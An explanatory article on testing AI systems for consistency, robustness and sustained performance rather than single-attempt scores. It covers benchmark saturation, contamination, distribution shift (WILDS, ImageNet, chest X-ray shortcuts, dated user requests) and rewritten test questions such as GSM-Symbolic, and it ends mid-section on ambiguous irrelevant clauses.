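# Testing AI systems for robustness and sustained work instead of one-shot performance

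## What a one-shot benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models and report progress, and customers and governments rely on the same numbers when they decide what to buy or regulate. Most benchmarks present each task in one fixed form, score the result and report the share of tasks the system got right. A test of this kind is a one-shot benchmark. (The name has nothing to do with "one-shot prompting", which means giving a model one worked example.)

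Researchers have proposed many tests to supplement or replace one-shot benchmarks because a one-shot score gives only indirect evidence of what users need to know. Someone who hands work to an AI system wants to know whether it will succeed again tomorrow, even if the request is worded differently or a tool fails halfway through, and whether it can manage a job that lasts a week.

### From question to score

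GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest benchmarks, is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. It tests a model, which is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The evaluator pastes a question and its options into a template, which typically includes an instruction to end with the letter of the chosen option. The evaluator also sets the temperature, a number that controls how random the model's word choices are. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. A short program then finds the letter in the response, compares it with the answer key, and records a one if they match or a zero if they don't.

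*Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research group Epoch AI, compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found different templates and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different settings on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeating a single setting produced a spread of about the same size. With 198 questions, differences of a few points are hard to tell from luck. Epoch AI also recorded 15% for one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because the scoring program gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format.

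One complete attempt at a task is a run, and the usual summary of many runs is pass@1, the average share of tasks solved on a single run. With N tasks, m runs of each, and c_i successes on task i:

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (c_i / m)

For example, the AI company Liquid AI's documentation for its *GPQA Diamond* test says that it samples each question five times and divides the number of correct answers by all 990 attempts. The repeats make the average steadier but do not change what it measures, because the formula counts every attempt separately and ignores which correct answers came from the same question.

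Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. As OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used for grading. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the rest already pass and should continue to. The agent gets credit only if all the tests pass.

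An agent also needs a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that supplies its tools, manages the text it can read and runs its loop of actions. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, therefore treat the model and its harness as one test subject. An agent's score reflects both, so attributing it to the model alone is sometimes a mistake.

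### What the average leaves out

Two models can both score 80% on a one-shot benchmark (pass@1) with different patterns of errors. One might answer four fifths of the questions correctly every time and the rest never, while the other has an 80% chance on every question. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly in five runs out of five, the first model still scores 80%, but the second scores about 33%. Researchers write this stricter measure as pass^k, where k is the number of runs. A user could work around the first model's gaps once they were known, but would need to check everything the second model produced.

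In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy and gave them to 18 models. The best five scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when the score required success across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

That stricter score combines two properties, consistency and robustness, and a model can fail it for lack of either. Consistency is how far repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. Robustness is how far performance holds when the inputs or conditions change. For an agent that books travel, a tester could measure consistency by sending the same request ten times, and robustness by rewording the request or having the airline's website return an error. A model can have either property without the other. One that gives the same wrong answer on every run is perfectly consistent.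 Another might keep the same average score when the questions are reworded, but answer a different four fifths of them correctly each time.

Longitudinal performance is how well a system does over successive rounds, sessions or days in which its earlier work affects its later work. If the travel agent manages one person's bookings for a month, a wrong date entered on Monday can spoil the hotel reservation on Thursday. A system with a high one-shot score may still do poorly over many rounds. If an agent gets each round right 95% of the time and any single failure ruins the whole job, it finishes 20 rounds without a failure only 36% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, and one that builds on them may do worse, so the one-shot score alone cannot predict longitudinal performance.

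### When the conditions of use differ from the test

Much of the concern about robustness is about distribution shift, a difference between the data or conditions a system was trained or tested on and those present when it is used. Statisticians classify these shifts by what has changed. For a program that sorts a shop's incoming email into orders, complaints and refund requests, the input X is an email and the right answer Y is its category.

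- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Customers start writing from their phones, in clipped phrases full of abbreviations. In symbols, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not.
- **Label shift:** the answers change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. After Christmas, refund requests triple, though each one reads like a refund request in June. P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not.
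- **Concept shift:** the relation between input and answer changes. The shop decides to repair damaged goods instead of refunding them, so an email that belonged in one folder last month belongs in another now. P(Y | X) itself changes.

Truong and Koyejo apply the same scheme to benchmarks, but let Y stand for the tested model's result on an item. Covariate shift then means that the mix of questions differs between the test and actual use. The scheme also shows when an old score remains usable. In their example, a mathematics benchmark is 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, while actual use divides evenly among the three. If a model gets 90% of the algebra and 60% of everything else right, its benchmark score is 78%, but its expected score in use is 70%. Weighting each algebra result by 5/9 and every other result by 5/3 gives the corrected score without running the model again.

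The correction works only if the model does equally well on a given kind of question in both settings. If its behavior on the same items has changed, for instance after an update or a new prompt template, reweighting old results cannot show how well it does now, and evaluators have to test it again under the new conditions. Evaluators often do not know which situation applies, which is a good reason to test under changed conditions directly.

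### Saturation

Two further problems have pushed researchers toward new tests. One is saturation, where scores crowd together near the maximum and the test stops separating the best systems. Replacement tests can become outdated quickly too. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in January 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, presented Humanity's Last Exam as a response to models passing 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. By October, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, listed the original exam among the "legacy" evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with GPQA Diamond.

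In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that limit, say at 40%, the benchmark has stagnated and may become useful again when better models arrive. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's estimated error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

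That count depends heavily on how the error is estimated. The method treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that huge test sets do not dominate the comparison. For a 200-question test with top scores of 94% and 92%, the index is 0.96, or "very high". Using all 200 questions would give 0.54, or "moderate". Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category under that change, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changes. The index also does not include the absolute level of the scores, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. Their finding that larger test sets saturate less is more useful than the count. They also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

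A benchmark may saturate because models have mastered the task or because its scoring is crude. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that much of the apparent saturation came from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. On the programming benchmark ALE-Bench, for example, the ten best agents tie when scored on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores clearly separate them. Giving partial credit on existing tasks may therefore be enough to rank systems again without adding harder ones, although it would not show whether they can repeat their successes.

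### Contamination

The other problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers collect the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or practice sets that resemble them. Some developers include test items deliberately to raise their models' scores.

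OpenAI tested whether models had already seen material from SWE-bench Verified. It had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per task, and used further checks to make sure the questioner had not given the answer away. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The test showed that the models had seen some of the material, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

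Experiments that control the training data come closer to an answer. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched a sample of that data for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set of CodeForces programming competition problems. The standard filters for removing test items, applied together, caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

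They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half whose duplicates the model had never seen. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Performance on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve, which suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's style of problem more than a general skill. This inference is the weakest, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles from the start and a modest gain in ability might not have shown. The gains on MuSR are stronger evidence, and they mean that holding back some of a benchmark's questions protects less against inflated scores than it appears to.

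### The case for keeping one-shot tests

One-shot benchmarks are still useful, partly because they are quick and cheap to run. A program can grade 990 multiple-choice answers in moments, whereas a single long software project can cost tens of thousands of dollars to run and may need people to judge the result. Scores are also comparable across models, at least when evaluators hold the settings fixed, because every model gets the same questions and answer key. In Epoch AI's podcast conversation *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski argues that people will keep wanting a quick way to see which of two new models is better. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, adds that even a test that models ace on the day of its release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite one. Adamczewski is more cautious about what such scores imply.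 He had expected AI to have much larger economic effects by the time models could answer half of the GPQA questions correctly.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) concedes that the classic recipe for reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. These benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade, that took experts no more than several hours, and that experts still did better than AI systems. The essay recommends giving up at least one of these features and keeping the rest. It also argues that reasoning tests are still useful for diagnosing failures. When an agent fails at a long practical task, the cause may be a problem it could not reason through or something else. A short test of the reasoning step can help distinguish the two.

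Robustness tests also depend on one-shot tests, even when they are designed to correct the flaws of one-shot testing. To say that a disturbance lowered an agent's score by ten points, an evaluator needs the agent's score without the disturbance, which is usually an ordinary one-shot result.

Some researchers would go further and test AI systems within human teams, but most proposals keep a set of tasks and a scoring rule and change one of the following:

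- the data, by drawing it from another source or a later date;
- the question, by altering its wording, numbers or other details;
- the number of attempts, and how many of them must succeed;
- the tools and instructions, by introducing faults or changes while an agent works;
- the continuity of the work, by interrupting a task or switching between several unfinished ones;
- the duration, by extending the work over many rounds or days.

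## Testing on data from another source or a later date

Evaluators can test a system on data from a source or period that its training data did not cover, keeping the task the same, and compare the result with its score on familiar data. This measures how well the system handles natural distribution shifts, which occur when hospitals prepare microscope slides differently, cities change between satellite photographs, or new users phrase requests differently from earlier ones.

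### Splitting the data and measuring the drop

Splitting data by source or date requires a record of where or when each item originated. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which every item has an input, a right answer and a label for its source. In Camelyon17, the input is a small patch from an image of a lymph node, the answer is whether the patch contains tumor tissue, and the source is one of five hospitals. The team trained a classifier on patches from some of the hospitals and tested it on patches from another. They split a set of satellite images by date, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onward. For a set of product reviews, they tested on reviewers who were absent from the training data. They scored the model by its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, because a good average can hide low accuracy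 for some reviewers.

The simplest measure of the drop is the original accuracy minus the shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, the classifier scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the unfamiliar one, a drop of 22.9 points. But the unfamiliar hospital's patches might be harder to classify. Koh and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to distinguish when they are densely packed, so if the North American fields were denser, even a model trained on them would do worse there.

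They therefore keep the test images fixed and change the training data. One model trains only on the old region, another trains on a mixture of both, and both take the same test in the new region:

drop = accuracy after mixed training − accuracy after old-region training

For wheat, this gives 63.3% − 49.6% = 13.7 points. Both models were tested on the same images, so harder images cannot explain the difference. The Camelyon17 figure comes from the simpler subtraction, so it may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

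Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, so the ten drops do not show how often natural shifts hurt performance. They left out datasets where performance barely changed, including object recognition in driving footage from different places and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews from different users and years.

### From ImageNet to "accuracy on the line"

In an influential early test of this kind, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) replicated the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that had been a leading image recognition benchmark for almost a decade. They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had paid online workers check them using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new set, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

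Researchers had tuned models against the old test set for years, so its scores might have been inflated. In that case, the newest models should have gained little on the new photographs. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, although they could not rule out that tuning had hurt all models equally. To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, they built three test sets from the same pool, varying how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the named object. Average accuracy on these sets ranged from 12 points lower than on the original test to 2 points higher.

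They also offered a simple model of why harder items would leave the ranking intact. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher μ lowers every model's accuracy without changing their order. For example, a rise in μ that takes one model from 80% to 67% takes a weaker one from 60% to 44%.

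WILDS extended this kind of testing from a near-copy of a benchmark to data from different hospitals, regions, users and years. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy on original and shifted data across image, satellite, wildlife and synthetic tests. As *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* recounts, they found strong correlations between the two, though weaker ones in some cases, including Camelyon17. This pattern, which became known as accuracy on the line, supports using ordinary benchmarks to choose between models, because the original ranking often holds even if the scores are too high.

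### When a shortcut still works on the shifted test

A spurious correlation is an accidental link between some feature of the input and the right answer. If most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a model can classify most of them correctly from the ground alone. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks that use shifted data cannot expose such shortcuts because the shortcuts still work on that data.

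Suppose the background gives the right answer for 95% of the original photographs and 85% of those from another country. A model that uses only the background drops by ten points but still beats one that uses the animal and gets 80% right in both places. The second model would win only if the background gave the right answer for less than 80% of the new photographs, which could happen if the other country kept its cows on sand. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is generally useful only if the accidental correlation reverses in the shifted data or becomes sufficiently weak.

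Salaudeen and colleagues say that benchmarks without such a change are misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions, yet most of the leading datasets they audited display it. The audit included datasets from WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). On this view, the strong correlations that seemed reassuring in 2021 arose partly from how researchers chose the tests.

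The standard medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then scored the two groups separately and found an AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did much worse on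 untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

Testing the model at a second hospital might not reveal this problem. If most patients with collapsed lungs there also have drains, looking for a drain still works, and the model that relies on drains most may score highest at both hospitals. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers did better on images with drains in both of two public collections. It also cites an earlier result where AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.74 when a model trained on one collection was tested on the other. That drop shows that the model transfers poorly, but an evaluator who saw only the drop would not learn about the drains. A more revealing test would combine images of untreated collapsed lungs with images of people who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Such a test can be severe. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in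 Clinical Settings* (2021), ordinary models did worse than chance after the researchers added an extreme artificial correlation to the training data and reversed it in the test data.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 alone does not prove that the model looked for drains, because doctors often let a small collapse heal without one, and small collapses are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence that drains matter. Performance differed between men and women when the test set had its natural mix of drains, but no significant difference remained once both groups had the same share. Balancing the drains may also have balanced the severity of the cases. A cleaner check would compare collapses of the same size, using a dataset such as SIIM-ACR, in which a radiologist has outlined each pneumothorax (*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*,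 2026).

Overall correlations can also hide groups for which the ranking of models reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets where models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. A search for reversals will tend to find some, but these subsets had recognizable content. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives the example of chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

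The Stanford objection matters most where shortcuts are likely to fail in use. If the cows a system encounters in use will also be standing on grass, a misspecified benchmark may predict its performance well. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is well designed either, because noise also weakens correlations. On Camelyon17, one of the exceptions to accuracy on the line, scores at the unfamiliar hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points when the same kind of model was trained repeatedly. Even benchmarks built to expose shortcuts can give conflicting results. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that results on two of them, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated, so a training method that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

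### New users and new requests

For language models, natural shift often comes from changes in who the users are and what they ask. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the English requests by date, location and type of user (how early people started and how often they wrote). They paired these groups into 192 settings, such as training on requests from Tokyo and testing on requests from California.

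The 81 trained models were versions of three small open models: Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Seegmiller and Preum made 27 versions of each, training each version further on a different set of requests and the answers OpenAI's models had given.

Their abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in accuracy. The figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost. Its opponent, which they call an oracle, was the same base model trained on requests from the group that supplied the test. Both answered the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The 73% averages over very different results:

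| What differed between training and test | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% |

By this measure, training on older requests did little harm, since those models lost only slightly more often than they won. The other losses are so lopsided that unfamiliar requests may not fully explain them. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods on the study's main measure of similarity (0.61 against 0.54, where random samples score 0.96), yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high.

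The study's design may explain some of this. In the date comparisons, the two models trained on requests from overlapping periods, whereas in the other comparisons they trained on requests from entirely different groups. The oracle also trained on requests from the group of users who wrote the test requests. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated requests but noticed that heavy users often reused templates, so the oracle may have trained on close variants of some test requests.

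The 73% figure does not carry over to frontier models, which the study did not test under shift. It compared models of 7 to 14 billion parameters after further training on at most 10,000 requests each, while frontier developers train much larger models on far broader data. The larger Qwen model lost about as often as the smaller one, but that range of sizes is too narrow to support conclusions about frontier models. The evidence that requests themselves change is more general. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later requests tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, so test prompts from one year may poorly represent the next year's use.

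### Following performance through time

A comparison of two dates cannot show when a decline began, or whether the later data was simply harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, address both problems by testing models from many years on data from many later years. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy of a model trained on data from year t and tested on year τ. They divide it by the accuracy of a model trained on the test year itself:

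g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Suppose a model trained on images from 2010 scores 80% on images from that year and 60% on images from 2015. If a model trained on 2015 images scores only 63% on the 2015 images, the ratio of the older model's score to the newer model's is 0.95, and most of the 20-point drop comes from the 2015 images being harder. If the newer model scores 80%, the ratio is 0.75, and the drop comes from the older model's outdated training data.

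Iovine and colleagues build two metrics on this ratio. The stability horizon is the longest time after training at which the ratio still meets a chosen threshold. The temporal adaptation score is a model's average accuracy over several later years, divided by the average accuracy of models trained on those years. Another metric, the drift horizon, is the number of years until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a limit. It uses raw accuracy and includes rises as well as falls, so it does not distinguish the effect of harder data from that of an outdated model.

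On satellite images, a model that the team updated year by year had an average stability horizon of 5.1 years. But their threshold of 0.6 let a model count as stable after losing up to 40% of the attainable accuracy, and they looked only six years ahead.

These metrics require a newly trained model for every period. This is practical for a small image classifier but too expensive for a frontier language model, so evaluators of language models usually keep the model fixed and update the test. SWE-bench-Live regularly adds recent bug reports from open-source projects, so evaluators can choose tasks that appeared after a model's training data ends. FreshBench, created by Chenghao Zhu and colleagues, uses recent texts and questions about future events. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* reports that they found declining performance over time.

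### Why scores fall on newer items

Suppose a coding agent fixes 70% of the bugs reported before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, but only 50% of those reported afterward. Contamination may have inflated the score on the older bugs, or the newer bugs may be harder. The agent may also be fragile, for example because it relies on function names that a newer version of the software has replaced.

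Evaluators can check whether later tasks are harder by running models with different training cutoffs on the same dated tasks. If a model with a January cutoff starts to fail on tasks from January, and one with a July cutoff starts to fail on tasks from July, a general rise in difficulty cannot explain both patterns. If all the models decline at the same point, harder tasks are the more likely explanation.

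Evaluators can also match old and new tasks on a measure of difficulty, such as how long human developers took to fix each bug. They should match the mix of tasks too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* does this by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group. But matching depends on how well the measure captures difficulty. Recht and colleagues matched their main ImageNet set to the original on worker agreement, yet models still scored about 12 points lower on the new set. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) instead estimates difficulty from how much an image confuses a model, and attributes much of the drop on shifted data to a larger share of confusing images. But an image may confuse a model because it is unfamiliar, so this measure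 cannot fully separate the image's difficulty from the model's fragility.

If scores drop after each model's training cutoff, the cause could still be either contamination or fragility, because the model has seen neither the fixes published after that date nor the new software. Evaluators could separate the two by writing new bug-fixing tasks for old versions of the software, matched in difficulty to the older tasks. If the agent also does poorly on these, its earlier score probably came from fixes it had already seen. If it fails only on the new versions, the problem is fragility, and giving it the current documentation should recover some of the lost points.

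## Rewriting the test questions

Evaluators can also make new test items by editing existing benchmark items. The right answer to an edited item, called a variant, either stays the same or changes in a known way. Kelly and colleagues used close variants for the stricter score on Humanity's First Exam, and testers also paraphrase the instructions they give to agents. Because the evaluator chooses exactly what to change, a drop in score on variants should be easier to explain than a drop on data from another hospital or year.

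### Five changes to one problem

Each row below changes this word problem in a different way: "Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives 8 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The original answer is 3 × 12 − 8 = 28.

| Change | Variant | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 5 boxes of crayons with 14 crayons in each box. He gives 9 crayons to his sister. How many crayons does he have left? | 61 |
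| Paraphrase | Maya came home with 3 boxes of 12 pencils and handed 8 of the pencils to her brother. How many did she keep? | 28 |
| Irrelevant material | The original, plus "The shop closes at 6 o'clock." | 28 |
| Formatting noise | MAYA buys 3 boxs of pencils / with 12 pencils in each box. She gvies 8 pencils to her brother... | 28 |
| Small edit that changes the answer | Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gets 8 pencils from her brother. How many pencils does she have now? | 44 |

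For the first kind, the evaluator makes a template by replacing the details with variables. For example, if someone buys n boxes of k items and gives away g items, the answer is n × k − g. A program can then draw new values and calculate each answer. Programs can also add noise, but a person or a language model usually has to write paraphrases and irrelevant sentences.

The paraphrase, the irrelevant sentence and the noise preserve the meaning, so the answer should stay at 28. It should change in the other two variants. A model that has memorized "28" can pass the first three tests and fail the other two. A model that has instead memorized the method (multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third) will also answer the question about Omar's crayons correctly, but will still answer 28 when Maya receives pencils. Small edits to familiar problems are therefore the best of these tests for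 exposing a remembered solution.

### Checking the variants

Templates need conditions on the values they accept so that every variant is solvable. Without them, the pencil template could draw 2 boxes of 12 and a gift of 30, leaving Maya with −6 pencils. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and read ten random variants per template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

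A paraphrased question has no formula to supply its answer, so the evaluator keeps the old answer and relies on the paraphrase to preserve every relationship in the problem. For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) had language models write 520 paraphrases of 130 high-school competition problems, then checked them by hand. In one original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali gained 4x new dogs or took over x of Nate's, which gives x = 5. In the paper's example paraphrase, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives y signed copies to Alice. Signed copies do not add to her first editions, so the equation becomes (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), and the answer is 8. The answer key still has 5, so a model that reads the paraphrase literally is marked wrong.

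One faulty item does not show how common such errors are, but even a few would matter for the highest-scoring models. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the paraphrases, a difference of one problem out of 130. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was almost unchanged. The largest drop among the 34 models was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is too large for a few faulty items to explain.

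The variant should also be about as hard as the original. Evaluators can match the number of steps and the size of the numbers. The most direct check, which few evaluators run, is to give the originals to one group of people and the variants to another. If people's scores fall as far as the model's, the variants are simply harder.

### GSM-Symbolic and harder arithmetic

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 original questions and on rewritten versions of them. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the rewritten versions. Changing the names in a question affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers hypothesized that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were instead trying to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

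They also pointed to the variation in scores across the 50 sets of variants. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Luck could easily produce a gap that large. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would typically score about 18 points higher on the best of 50 sets than on the worst, although the gap would be smaller if it were almost certain to get some questions right.

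The drop in the average is better evidence, but it supports the conclusion about reasoning only if a system that reasons would lose nothing on the variants. People who understand arithmetic make more mistakes with larger numbers, garbled text or unclear questions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates robustness problems from fundamental failures, which come from a model's architecture and affect many tasks. A drop of a few points on rewritten questions is evidence of a robustness problem, but establishing a fundamental failure takes further work.

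Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested harder arithmetic as an explanation. They reran 20 of the original open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that the numbers in the variants tended to be larger than those in the original questions. They measured a question's numerical load L by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Maya's problem has a load of log 3 + log 12 + log 8 = 2.46, and Omar's has 2.80. They then fitted a model of this form for each language model:

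log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + c × L

Here, a is the baseline for a question and all its variants, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. If b is still clearly negative with L in the equation, larger numbers alone do not explain the drop.

Without L, the drop was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Adding L made it no longer significant for 4 of those 8. When the models wrote short programs to do the calculations, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the team could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

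A non-significant drop may still be real, since the comparison uses only 100 original questions and could easily miss a drop of a few points. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Most of the 2024 evidence came from small models too. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) notes that Gemma2-27B was the only open-weight model in the original study that was not small.

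For larger and more recent models, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, applied the same method to 248 questions in nine languages, with five versions of each variant. Their English results, as percentages correct, were:

| Model | Original | New names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers | New numbers and an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
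| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 94.6 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |

These models score within two points of one another on the original questions, but their scores span 13 points when the numbers in the questions are changed. The variants can therefore separate models that score about the same on the saturated original. Scores often dropped more in languages with less training data. In Twi, a language of Ghana, Gemini 3.0 Pro fell from 77.8% to 70.6% with new numbers.

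The settings probably lowered these scores. Xu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum, which makes arithmetic errors more likely. Users cannot turn it off completely in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, so these two models still had some extended reasoning while the other three had none. That may account for part of their lead.

### Irrelevant or ambiguous

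The most widely cited result from GSM-Symbolic is that adding irrelevant clauses to questions cut models' scores by up to 65%. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

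*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such clauses are ambiguous. Someone who mentions the small kiwis may want them left out, since there is little other reason to mention them. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released these questions, so the post's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One approved clause offered a bulk discount that did not apply to the order. A rejected one reclassified some of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change the total.

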